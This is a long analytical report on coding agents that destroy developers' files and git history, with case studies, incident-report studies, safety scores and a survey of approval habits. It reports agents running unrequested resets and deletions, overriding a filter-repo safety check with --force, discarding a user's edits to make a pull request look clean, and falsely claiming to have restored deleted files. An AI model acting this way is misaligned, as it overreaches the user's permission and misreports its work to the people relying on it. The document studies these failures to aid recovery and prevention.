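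The experiment did not compare recovery with and without git. If the developer had committed everything first, git could have restored the deleted source files in most of these tasks, but not a reset `.env` file that git ignored. The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, so two missing files were easy to notice. In a large project, where one build can change hundreds of files, an agent might miss them more easily.

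YoloFS didn't hinder ordinary work. Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks with it and 98% without it, and interrupted the user about half as often when using YoloFS. In a test that involved building and patching the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, apart from taking 3.5 seconds to apply more than 100,000 files at the end.

It runs only on Linux and covers only files, so it would not stop a request that deletes a database at a hosting company. Zhong and colleagues also leave conflicts between sessions to other systems. If the developer edits `pay.py` while the agent is changing its own copy, accepting the agent's version could overwrite the developer's, just as saved copies erased later work in Waghmare and Sufi's study.

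### How often models take destructive actions

Recovery matters less if models rarely destroy anything. OpenAI tests this and publishes results in its system cards, the reports on risks and safety tests that accompany its models. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), OpenAI warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` or a force-push. The company trains its models to avoid such actions and scores how well they do so while preserving the user's own changes. OwnYourAI, a consultancy's website, summarises the card, which gives these scores:

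| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |

A higher score is better. If the score is the share of test cases that a model passes, GPT-5.3-Codex still fails about one in eight. Its failure rate in everyday work would be different, because tests like this use situations likely to prompt a destructive command. The comparison between models is more useful, and most of the improvement came with the latest model. OpenAI (2025) had already covered data-destructive actions in its card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

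OpenAI reports a broader test for GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship model. In both its system card and its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions in browsers and professional computer environments. The examples include unauthorised transactions and attempts to get around controls, as well as data loss.

In OpenAI's test of computer use, as reported by the developer site Tenten, the rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With OpenAI's Auto-Review feature on, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. These rates can't be compared with the Codex scores, because they cover different behaviour in different settings, and they don't show how often Astra runs a destructive git command.

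OpenAI wrote and ran these tests on its own models. *SABER* (2026), a developer's blog post about an outside benchmark of the same name, reports a less encouraging result: models rarely give a well-reasoned refusal before they carry out an unsafe action. It also recommends Codex's permission profiles, which can stop commands from writing outside the project folder. The standard profile still lets an agent write inside the folder, so `.env` and `dev.sqlite` need their own rules.

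## Reported losses, case by case

Unlike researchers running a controlled test, who know exactly what each project contained, people who lose work to an agent in daily use often find out what git had stored only when they try to recover it. Most of the accounts below come from the person affected, usually in a forum post soon after the loss, and several end before it is clear whether any work was recovered.

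### Work that nobody had committed

One ordinary command, `git restore`, caused the smallest of these losses. The user who posted *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox* on Cursor's forum had added several entries to a bibliography file, `Biblio/ref.bib`, without committing them. The user gave the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit some of the files. The agent ran `git restore` on those files, which returned them to their last committed versions. The user could not find the new entries in git's history or Cursor's.

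The agent could have followed the instruction by leaving those files alone. If they were already staged, `git restore --staged` would have kept them out of the commit and left the edits on disk. The sandbox mentioned in the title didn't help, because a sandbox that lets an agent edit the project also lets it discard edits there.

Cursor's staff saw the command in the user's screenshot and called this a known issue. They advised turning off Auto-Run, the setting that lets the agent execute terminal commands without asking. Another forum user argued that it wasn't a bug because the command had executed successfully. Git did run the command correctly, but nobody had asked the agent to use it.

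A larger loss followed in August 2026. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, Prejsnar describes having Cursor restructure oversized classes in a Java desktop program. The project folder already contained a lot of uncommitted work, and the plan required the agent to finish every item before stopping. The agent started several subagents that edited the same folder at once and overwrote each other's changes.

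The clean-up then used `git reset --hard` and something like `git clean`. He writes that these commands "were reported", so he may be relying on the agent's account. The clean-up erased his earlier work, along with a set of policy files for the project's agents that nobody had committed. The agent immediately began rewriting the lost code, which used a lot of tokens and left the project only partly rebuilt.

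Cursor's staff replied with a list of places to look:

- `git stash list` and `git fsck --lost-found`, in case git had a copy after all
- the editor's Timeline, which they called the best chance for the policy files
- Windows Previous Versions or File History, for files that `git clean` had deleted
- Cursor's own checkpoints, for files the agent had edited in that session

They told him to try soon, before further changes overwrote anything, but warned that git usually can't recover work lost this way. `git fsck` would have helped only if somebody had staged the files. Nobody reported in the thread whether any of it worked.

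The staff suggested using a separate worktree for each task next time. That would have kept the subagents apart, but he would have had to commit first, because new worktrees don't include uncommitted work.

In the Antigravity case from the first section, Saw_Moe lost a week's work on a web application when the agent in Google's programming tool tried to delete a folder named `[id]` that conflicted with another. By the agent's account, its `rd /s /q` command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed the application's code, components, libraries and `package.json`. Deleting one small folder takes about a second, so a delete command still running after a minute is worth stopping. Google's representative apologised, passed the case on and asked for a bug report. Nobody in the thread reports that the files were recovered.

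### What an editor's history can return

One person in that thread suggested Local History, which had helped them after a similar loss. Visual Studio Code and the editors derived from it, including Cursor and Antigravity, keep a copy of a file each time the user saves it in the editor. The copies are in the editor's data folder, so they survive when a command deletes the project. To recover a deleted file, the user opens the command palette, chooses "Local History: Find Entry to Restore" and types the file's name. The Timeline that Cursor's staff recommended shows the same copies for one file.

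It restores one file at a time, which is slow after a large deletion. The person in the thread had written a script to do this and recommended committing the recovered files immediately.

Editor history is also incomplete. It doesn't normally include files that a terminal command wrote, or that an agent such as Claude Code wrote from outside the editor. By default, Visual Studio Code keeps at most 50 versions of a file and leaves out files larger than 256 KB. A long bibliography can exceed that size, though the user who lost the entries in `ref.bib` doesn't mention how large the file was. Editor history is therefore most useful for what git is most likely to lack, such as notes and settings that a person typed and never committed.

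### History deleted along with the files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with most of the project's git history. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treated this as an allegation and noted that the post had since disappeared. The other news stories retell the same post, so they don't independently confirm it.

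A second article, TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, describes the task. The developer had asked the agent for eleven repairs to programs that analyse historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, it had to rebuild the "mirror", the folder of test copies. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files.

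According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, the agent wrote its own Python script to clear the old mirror. The script was meant not to follow symbolic links, but it followed Windows junctions, which are not symbolic links, and deleted the files it found there. This is an easy mistake to make because Python's usual test for a symbolic link, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and Python had no separate test for junctions until version 3.12. The script deleted 55,550 files but was supposed to delete only 7,332 of them.

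The script also removed `.git/objects`, `.git/refs` and `.git/logs`, which held the stored contents, the branches and the reflog. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but an index contains only names and identifiers, so git couldn't restore any of the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local repository isn't an independent backup when the same command can reach both the files and the history.

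Reddit users suggested file-recovery software and Shadow Copy, the Windows feature behind Previous Versions. Shadow Copy helps only if Windows was already making copies of that drive. Recovery software searches the disk for data that hasn't been overwritten, and on a solid-state drive deleted data is often gone within minutes. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* says that nobody gave definite information on how much was recovered.

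*How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes the other loss of history. The developer had built a project entirely with Claude Code, in about 32 commits, and had never pushed it. He asked the agent to remove a file from the history completely. The agent first created a branch called `backup/pre-history-rewrite`, then ran `git filter-repo`. When the program's safety check stopped it, the agent added `--force`, and only seven commits remained.

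The backup branch was useless because a branch is only a pointer to a commit in the same repository, and `filter-repo` rewrites every branch unless the user names particular ones with `--refs`. Afterwards both branches pointed to the same new commit, and the program had pruned the old commits. The agent reported the loss at once and said it had combined two rewrites without checking how they would interact. The writer puts much of the blame on himself for not pushing and for how he phrased the request.

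He now recommends making a full copy outside the repository with `git bundle`, which packs the history into a single file. He also added a hook that blocks dangerous git commands.

### Rebuilding a project from session logs

He recovered the project from Claude Code's session logs, which record every message and tool call. When the agent writes a file, the log contains its full text, and when the agent edits one, the log contains both the replaced text and the new text. Applying these writes and edits in order works only if nothing else changed the files. The log doesn't include a line that the user corrected in an editor or a file that a shell command generated.

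He filled some gaps from the log, which usually contains the text of any file the agent read, including changes made by hand. He found more versions in Claude Code's checkpoints. After a few hours, he had recovered most of the files in full, but not the git history.

He then spent three days building `claude-code-replay`, a tool that also reruns the git commands in the log. Many logged commands combine several operations, and some would fail in an empty folder. The tool therefore gives the commands to Claude in batches of up to 100, with a list of the files that should exist at that point. Claude selects which commands, or parts of commands, to rerun.

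To test the tool, he ran it three times on each of three projects whose complete history he still had. Eight of the nine runs succeeded. In the ninth, the material exceeded the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The rebuilt projects matched the originals byte for byte, and even the commit identifiers could match. Git computes an identifier from the files, the message, the author, the dates and the previous commit, so the tool had to reproduce all of these to produce a matching identifier.

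The result is impressive, but it comes from a small test that the tool's developer ran on his own projects. He also warns that the tool works only for projects that Claude Code created from start to finish. On a team, where people and several agents edit the same files, the log of any one session would contain only part of the work.

In *Recovering a Claude Code session your picker will not show you*, Schipper (2026) describes losing a session about two hours in, when the Linux environment on his Windows computer crashed. `claude --resume`, which lists earlier sessions, didn't show it, but the transcript was intact on disk. Claude Code appends each new event to a text file, so a crash leaves the earlier part readable.

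Anyone who may need the logs should copy them somewhere safe first. Claude Code normally keeps them in the home directory and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. The logs also preserve whatever a history rewrite was meant to remove, so if the file in the `filter-repo` case had contained a password, the logs would still have contained it.

### Work that git still had

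Some losses look worse than they are. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* (March 2026), Kunze reported that an agent had removed credential files from a Raspberry Pi, the small computer that ran his application. He knows little about git and leaves it to Cursor. He asked for "git and sync", meaning he wanted his PC and the Pi to have the same clean state. A push to the Pi had failed because the Pi's working tree contained uncommitted changes.

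The agent connected to the Pi and ran `git stash push -u`. The push then succeeded, but the `-u` option had also moved untracked files into the stash, including credentials that the application needed to run. The credentials weren't in `.gitignore`, so the command didn't skip them.

Cursor's staff told Kunze that the files should still be in the stash and explained how to extract only the untracked ones, in case the rest conflicted with the newly pushed code. Kunze did not confirm that he had done so before the thread closed. Unless somebody had dropped the stash, git could have restored every credential file, even though no one had ever committed them.

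Six days later, changes to 45 files disappeared from Razumovskiy's working directory in the middle of a session of about two and a half hours (*Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*). The reflog shows a reset at 22:05:11 on 28 March, and a stash commit is dated one second earlier. Running `git stash` alone creates that reset entry, so there was probably only one command. The agent was only reading code at the time, and it kept working with the old versions of the files without noticing that the changes were gone.

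Razumovskiy found the stash and says recovery was possible. Somebody had dropped the stash by the time Cursor's staff asked to see it, but `git fsck --dangling --no-reflogs` still found its commit, which added 641 lines and removed 183.

Nobody in the thread established what ran the command. The user suspected Cursor's checkpoints, but Cursor's staff said these are separate from git and don't use `git stash`. They called it an apparent bug in an internal operation and opened an engineering ticket. He had also tested whether Cursor runs a stash when it summarises a long conversation, and it didn't. The stash's author is listed as "git stash", the name git uses when it finds no configured user name, which suggests the command ran without his usual settings. He has since written a rule that the agent must stop work whenever `git stash list` prints anything. The rule makes sense because new edits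 to the old files could conflict with the stashed ones.

Another developer opened the editor and saw 876 files, about 181,000 lines, listed as untracked. The files were still on disk and the history was intact, but the latest version in git contained only seven files. The developer had Claude search the transcripts for the cause, then described the incident on their blog.

Ten Claude Code sessions had been working in one folder with a shared index. One hook ran `git add` after each edit, and another committed the staged changes at the end of each session. Sometime before 03:33, the index disappeared or became corrupt. The next `git add` created a new index containing a single file, and the hook committed it. Git compares the index with the previous commit, so it recorded every other file as deleted. A model wrote the commit message, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files",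 which made the accident look like routine tidying.

The developer restored everything by checking out the files from the commit before the bad one. That works, but it also replaces newer versions on disk with the committed ones. This command rebuilds the index and leaves the disk alone:

```
git restore --source=03b2563~1 --staged .
```

The developer blames the lost index on a collision between sessions, which is plausible but unproven. Git normally replaces the index with a single rename, so the file should never be missing, but this folder was shared between a container and its host and may have behaved differently. The developer now plans to give each session its own worktree, which would stop sessions from sharing an index. In the meantime, a new check blocks any automatic commit that deletes more than ten files and has more deletions than additions.

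### A home directory rebuilt from fragments

On 26 August 2026, Guillemot lost nearly everything on the machine he worked on. He writes in *Bad news* (2026) that he had asked Claude to build a sandbox that would safely delete the gigabytes of leftovers agents were putting in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. During a review, the model pointed out that a link inside `/tmp` could cause a script to delete data elsewhere, much as the junctions did a few weeks later. Claude then wrote a stricter deletion script and tested it on Guillemot's home directory.

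Guillemot says the safeguard didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. By the time Guillemot stopped the command, it had removed 700 GB, including a week's work, but not the junk in `/tmp`.

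Many of the files were on GitHub. For the rest, Guillemot had Codex search several places at once, and it found pieces in git, session logs, extra worktrees and the store of Nix, a package manager that keeps what it builds outside the home directory. Some of the leftovers in `/tmp` that he had set out to delete were also useful. Tom's Hardware says he got most of his data back, but neither account lists what was still missing.

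The recovery went well partly because he is a developer whose work leaves copies in many places. Family photographs or a tax return in the same home directory would probably have had no other copy. The recovered pieces need checking, because an old session log or worktree may not hold the latest version.

### A reset blamed on the wrong program

At the end of March 2026, a Claude Code user reported that uncommitted work kept vanishing every ten minutes. A day later, Bob (2026) repeated this as fact in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, writing that Claude Code itself was secretly running `git fetch` and `git reset --hard origin/main` every 600 seconds.

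Zhang recounts in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the reporter later found the real cause, a tool that the reporter had written and was testing on the same machine. The tool reset a folder to match the remote each time it checked for updates, and its settings pointed at the folder where Claude Code was working. Before that, somebody who had looked into Claude Code's behaviour found no code that runs such a reset and suggested, also wrongly, that the cause was a recurring prompt the user had scheduled.

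The user had checked for git processes every tenth of a second and found none around the times of the resets. The resets may have run between two checks, since a reset can finish in less than a tenth of a second. Zhang instead attributes the result to the tool's use of GitPython, a programming library that supposedly works without starting the git program. That explanation is less likely because GitPython does start the git program for most operations.

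The reflog records when a reset happened but not which program ran it. Claude Code's transcript lists the commands the agent ran, so comparing the two is a good first step. If the transcript has no command at that time, the cause may be another tool, a hook or the harness itself. Sometimes the agent is to blame, though. Zhang lists a separate report in which Claude assured the user that a hard reset was safe, then ran it and destroyed hours of work.

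The reporter doesn't mention getting the uncommitted edits back.

### Whether committing and pushing would have helped

People who lose work are usually told they should have committed and pushed. In the junctions case, TechRadar quotes a description of the loss as "a major skill issue" from an automatic summary of the Reddit thread. It also reports that commenters described GitHub as a "save button".

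A commit alone would have saved the bibliography entries, but the user had just asked for some files to stay out of a commit. A temporary commit on a separate branch would have protected those files without adding them to the main history. Saw_Moe would have needed a push or another backup as well as a commit.

It is also right about the `filter-repo` case, but only the part about pushing. The agent rewrote all of the project's roughly 32 commits. Even a remote copy would have been at risk if the writer hadn't noticed the missing commits, because people usually force-push after removing a file from history.

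In the junctions case, the advice would have helped much less than the commenters assumed. The surviving index listed 7,221 paths, while the script deleted 48,218 live files. If the project had no other repositories, git was tracking at most 15% of the deleted files, and pushing every commit would have left about 41,000 without a copy. Those may have been market data or files that a program could regenerate, but the accounts don't make this clear. A backup of the whole folder would have covered them.

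Prejsnar could have kept his earlier work and the policy files by committing them before the agent started. That commit would not have saved what the subagents wrote afterwards and then overwrote. Cursor's staff said the cause of the loss was "on our side, not your setup", because Auto-Run had let destructive commands run with nobody watching.

Committing the files would have been the wrong remedy for Kunze because they were credentials. He needed a line in `.gitignore` and a copy somewhere safe. The advice to commit also assumes that users run git themselves, but Kunze had left git to the agent, which removed the files to make a push succeed.

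The developer with the 876 untracked files was already following the advice to commit often, using hooks to commit automatically. Those hooks made the bad commit, so committing more often wouldn't have prevented it, but the earlier commits made it easy to repair.

People don't generally push a 700 GB home directory to GitHub, and many who use coding agents don't work in a repository at all. Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* describes the case of Zac, an American who sells mortgages and automates most of his work with Claude Code. On the night of 6 October 2026, a malformed PowerShell command emptied his C: drive while the agent was running with permission checks switched off. He recovered 98% of his files from a network storage device that copied the whole machine every evening.

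Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the tool's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs, would almost certainly have blocked the command. It might have, but the backup worked without anyone having to predict what the agent would do.

| Case | What removed the work | What git or a remote had | What came back, and from where | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
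| Bibliography in Cursor | `git restore` | the file without the new entries | nothing | the user |
| Java program in Cursor | overlapping subagents, then reported `git reset --hard` and `git clean` | none of the uncommitted work or policy files | nothing reported, though the agent rewrote part of the code | the user |
| Web application in Antigravity | `rd /s /q` | no copy mentioned | nothing reported | the user, quoting the agent |
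| Test mirror with junctions | the agent's Python script | an index of 7,221 paths without their contents | not known | news sites, from one deleted post |
| History rewrite | `git filter-repo --force` | 7 of about 32 commits, none pushed | most files, then the history, from session logs | the developer |
| Credentials on a Raspberry Pi | `git stash push -u` | the credentials, in a stash | not confirmed | the user |
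| 45 files in Cursor | a stash of unknown origin | all the changes, in the stash | the changes, from the stash | the user, with logs that Cursor's agent collected |
| 876 untracked files | automatic `git add` and commit | every file, in the previous commit | everything, from that commit | the developer |
| Home directory | the clean-up step of a test | many files, on GitHub | most data, from GitHub, git, Nix, session logs and leftovers | the developer and a news site |
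| Resets every ten minutes | the reporter's own tool | nothing uncommitted | nothing reported | the reporter, who corrected the first report |
| C: drive | a PowerShell command | no repository mentioned | 98% of files, from a nightly backup | a news site, from the user's post |

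## What collections of public reports show

A single account shows that a loss can happen, but not that it is typical. Three studies published in 2026 each collect many public reports. Two deal with recovery, and the third classifies bugs in three popular harnesses. All three studies rely heavily on GitHub issues, the public pages where users report problems to a tool's developers.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

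Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in the study that led to the YoloFS filesystem. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports, 205 of them, were GitHub issues, and 31 were posts on social media. Another 25 came from the forums of the tools' makers, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's catalogue of security flaws, the National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other harnesses for the remaining 35.

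Many of the 290 reports don't describe a loss:

- 158 are incidents, in which an agent did confirmed harm.
- 49 are exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack the user through the agent.
- 83 are weaknesses, meaning flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. Some are complaints that a harness asks for permission too often.

The researchers assessed damage only for the 207 incidents and exploits, so nearly a quarter of the cases behind the percentages below are demonstrations of attacks rather than accidents in daily work.

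The researchers read 100 reports themselves to define the labels. A language-model agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the rest of its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

In 44% of cases the agent had written to files it should have left alone, for example by replacing source code with placeholders or cutting a file to zero bytes. In 39% it had deleted files, and in 17% it had leaked secrets. Git can reverse both overwrites and deletions if somebody committed the file first, so 83% of the cases involved a kind of damage that git can undo in principle. But the project's repository doesn't help in the 42% of cases with harm outside the project. That harm affected system files in 15% of all cases, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%.

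### How much of the damage people could undo

The researchers also recorded whether the user could recover, excluding reports where this was unknown. At most 207 reports remain, so the 31% in the first row of the table is no more than about 64 cases. The study doesn't break these shares down by whether the project used git, so the last column is an inference from the researchers' examples and the four conditions in the first section.

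| Outcome | Share | Researchers' example | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | 31% | `git checkout` | where git did the restoring, all four conditions held |
| Undone with substantial effort | 29% | restoring from backups | git had no usable copy, but another copy lay out of the agent's reach |
| Partial loss | 17% | work not yet committed | git had not recorded the content |
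| Total loss | 23% | personal data without backups | git had not recorded the content, and nobody had another copy |

Altogether, 40% of the cases, or at most about 83 reports, ended in a loss that the user could not fully undo. Even one such case would show that git cannot restore everything an agent breaks.

The table has no separate row for harm that goes beyond changed files, such as leaked credentials. The shares also don't distinguish cases where git had recorded the work but the record had expired or somebody had pruned it.

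Someone who knew git well might have been able to recover some of the 40%, because a label based on a user's post can only reflect what the user knew or tried. The study summarizes each report in one line. One summary describes an agent "permanently deleting 3 days of stashed work" with `git stash drop`, and another describes two hard resets as destroying unpushed commits as well as uncommitted work. Dropped stashes and commits are normally recoverable for a while, but the summaries don't give the recovery label for either case.

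In at least nine of the summaries, git itself caused losses when a reset, checkout or restore discarded uncommitted work. One agent threw away a user's unrelated edits to make a pull request look clean. Another reset the folder to match the remote while several agents were working at once, erasing two days of infrastructure code.

Git's copies of lost work can expire, so it matters how soon users notice. Among cases where the researchers could tell, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the user never noticed, and a security researcher reported the harm.

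Where a report included the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% made false claims, sometimes about the recovery itself. Codex, for example, deleted a user's uncommitted files twice and then falsely claimed to have restored them from git. It's therefore better to open a file to check that it was restored than to rely on the agent's word.

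### 128 reports of recovery features in use

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines what happens when people use their tools' built-in recovery features. It covers 50 systems, with evidence up to 9 November 2026: 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes (programs such as n8n and OpenHands that keep agents working over long periods) and 12 research prototypes.

Hapuarachchi checked each system for eight kinds of recovery feature and graded the public evidence for each feature. The highest grade required a report from an identifiable user who had relied on the feature in real work. There were 128 such reports, all for harnesses and runtimes. The run recovered fully in 19 of them, partially in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

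| Feature | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming a session from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Asking a person to approve or interrupt | 22 | 7 |
| Rolling back or undoing the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and automatic checks of the agent's work | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for effects on outside systems | 0 | none |

The overall result, 19 recoveries in 128 reports, is weak evidence about git because most of these features don't restore files. In a typical complaint about resuming, a session restarted without its settings, or only after the user had deleted stale lock files by hand. These problems were irritating, but no work was lost.

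Rollback is the feature closest to what developers expect of git, and one of the 15 reports about it describes a full recovery. One user of Aider, a coding agent that normally commits its own edits to git, ran `/undo` to remove a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Hapuarachchi doesn't explain how the command worked, but a hard reset has the same effect.

A Kilo Code user found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. Claude Code's checkpoints have the same gap. Both users had to work out for themselves what the undo had changed.

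Approval resulted in seven full recoveries and nine failures. It worked when somebody interrupted an agent stuck in a loop. It failed when a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stuck package installation and the agent then ran `rm -rf` on the user's home folders.

Logs had the best record, as none of the 25 reports about them describes a failure. A log can't restore a file by itself, but the user can read it to see what happened and then repair the damage, like the developer who rebuilt his project from Claude Code's session logs.

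Every harness in the study lacks compensation. Two runtimes, Langflow and Letta, can clean up if one of their own operations fails halfway, but they can't reverse a payment that an agent made. Three of the research prototypes have compensation that their developers have tested on benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real work.

The figure of 128 is the sum, across features, of the number of systems with a real-use report for each feature. Each system therefore contributes at most one outcome per feature, however many people use it, and the 15 rollback reports cover 15 systems. A harness in which thousands of developers undo changes successfully would count the same as an obscure one in which a single user has a bad experience.

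Language models did most of the labeling here too. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded all 50 systems without seeing the other's answers. They gave the same grade for 298 of the 400 combinations of system and feature. They also disagreed about the outcome of 35 reports that both had placed in the top grade. Agents settled the disagreements by checking the rules and the archived evidence, and Hapuarachchi then reviewed every final label.

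Those 35 disagreements equal more than a quarter of the final 128 reports, so the boundary between a full and a partial recovery is uncertain. No second person coded the reports independently. A different reader might move several cases between neighbouring columns, but probably not enough to raise the number of full recoveries from 19 to a majority.

### Destructive commands among reported bugs

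A list of all the bugs in a harness might better show how common destructive commands are. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, manually classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, drawn from issues closed by 12 December 2025. Two of the researchers independently decided which issues were real bugs and agreed well, and others helped settle the differences.

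Most of the bugs had nothing to do with lost work. Errors in communicating with a server made up 18.3%, terminal problems 14.0% and failed commands 12.7%. Several labels come close to destructive behaviour without matching it:

- 38 bugs (1.0%) were unauthorised modifications, where the tool went beyond what the user had asked for.
- 41 (1.1%) were silent or unauthorised actions.
- 121 (3.1%) were edits that the tool failed to apply correctly or applied to the wrong file.
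- 66 (1.7%) were security bugs, a type that includes destructive actions without proper safeguards.

The figures can't simply be added up, because the first three labels describe symptoms and the last comes from a separate classification by type. None of them measures the rate of destructive commands, because an unauthorised change may be harmless, such as an extra file, and a destructive change may be counted under another label.

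The selection rules probably also removed some relevant cases. Zhang and colleagues used only closed issues, which left out any report of lost work that was still open. They also removed reports they attributed to user error or wrong configuration, and they generally didn't count a model's wrong output as a bug unless the tool went wrong consistently. Under those rules, a single unwanted `git reset --hard` may not count as a bug, however much work it destroys.

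### Why a share of reports isn't a risk per session

People file an issue when something breaks. A developer who notices a bad edit, runs `git restore` and carries on has no reason to report it. Such a recovery might take ten seconds, and it isn't counted in the 31%.

The rules of both recovery studies widen this gap. Zhong and colleagues looked for misuse of files, so they didn't study ordinary bad code from agents, which is what developers most often discard with git. Hapuarachchi counted reports of particular uses and excluded statements of habit, such as "I undo Claude's mistakes with git every day." Of the 128 reports, 98 relied only on GitHub issues, and Hapuarachchi warns against reading the outcomes as a failure rate.

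An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap could be. Suppose developers run 100,000 agent sessions in a month, and afterwards a researcher finds 29 public reports of damage. In 9 of them the damage was easy to undo, and in 20 it was hard or impossible. That is 31% and 69%, the same split as in the real study. Three quite different months could have produced these reports:

| Invented month | Easy cases | Hard cases | Hard cases as a share of all damage | Sessions with hard damage |
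|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800, and people report 1 in 200 | 200, and people report 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 in 500 |
| B | 90, and people report 1 in 10 | 200, and people report 1 in 10 | 69% | 1 in 500 |
| C | 900, and people report 1 in 100 | 2,000, and people report 1 in 100 | 69% | 1 in 50 |

Nobody could tell months A, B and C apart from the reports alone. In month A, git or a similar tool easily repairs nine out of ten accidents, although most of the reports describe serious losses. Month C has the same reports as month B but ten times the risk per session.

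The ratio of hard to easy cases among the reports equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times as likely people are to report a hard case as an easy one. In month A, there is one hard case for every nine easy ones, and people are 20 times as likely to report a hard one, which gives 20 hard reports for every 9 easy ones. In the real study, the ratio among the reports is 69 to 31. If people were five times as likely to report a hard case, only about 31% of the damage would have been hard to undo, instead of 69%. None of the three studies measured this difference in reporting, though the factor is probably well above one.

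Calculating the risk per session would also require the number of sessions, which none of the studies has. Even the number of reports depends on where the researchers looked. Claude Code's issue tracker already held 14,804 issues when Zhang and colleagues collected their data. About half of the 97 Claude Code reports in Zhong and colleagues' study have issue numbers between roughly 32,500 and 35,200, so they come from a small part of the tracker. Such a sample is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of accidents happen, but it can't show whether they are becoming more common.

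A single entry in the study can also cover many people. For example, one entry covers a user of the Codex app for Windows who lost more than 370 GB of files outside the project, and at least eight others who described the same behaviour.

Other biases make the damage look smaller than it is. If an agent resets an ignored settings file to its defaults, the developer may blame the resulting fault on something else and never report the cause. A leaked key that nobody has misused yet may also go unreported. The 8% of users who never noticed the harm are in the study only because a security researcher found the problem. Agent users who aren't developers may not know that an issue tracker exists, and they are less likely to have a repository to restore from.

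## What surveys and usage records say about reliance on git

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have surveyed developers on whether they expect git to undo whatever a coding agent breaks, or tested whether that expectation makes them less careful. The closest evidence comes from surveys on how developers supervise agents and from Anthropic's records of how people use its products.

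Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of the developers in the company's latest survey used agents, almost double the share in its previous annual survey.

### A survey of 203 agent users

The most detailed survey is by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, they recruited current users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

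The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 122 for reasons such as incomplete answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, including five that identified themselves as bots or language models. They removed another 251, all from the social media group, for taking less than 13 minutes on a survey designed to take 20 to 30. They excluded the last seven after reading them, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

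Such strict screening probably removed some real developers who answer quickly. But the time limit removed nobody from the Prolific group, and the main estimates were in the same direction in both groups, so it probably didn't cause the results. The sample still doesn't represent developers in general. Nearly two thirds of respondents lived in the United States, 79% used Claude Code, and half used agents every day.

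Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. These included reading secrets, changing production settings and running destructive commands.

| Respondents | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% (130 of 203) |
| Those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
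| Those who review less of it | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Those who know of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Those who know of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The gap between 61% and 67% is small and could be chance, so people who check code carefully don't seem to check commands much more carefully than others. This matters for git because a command can delete an ignored file or a database without leaving a trace in the code they review.

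The 64% figure can sound worse than it is because it counts a developer who approves web searches without much thought the same as one who approves `rm -rf` that way. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is reasonable. For single types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and outside services, with destructive commands in between.

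When asked why they step in while an agent works, 65% of respondents chose the agent misunderstanding the task, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Some of the 66% who didn't choose a destructive command may never have seen an agent about to run one, or may have set up their harness to block it, so the result doesn't mean they would let it run.

### More autonomy without more safeguards

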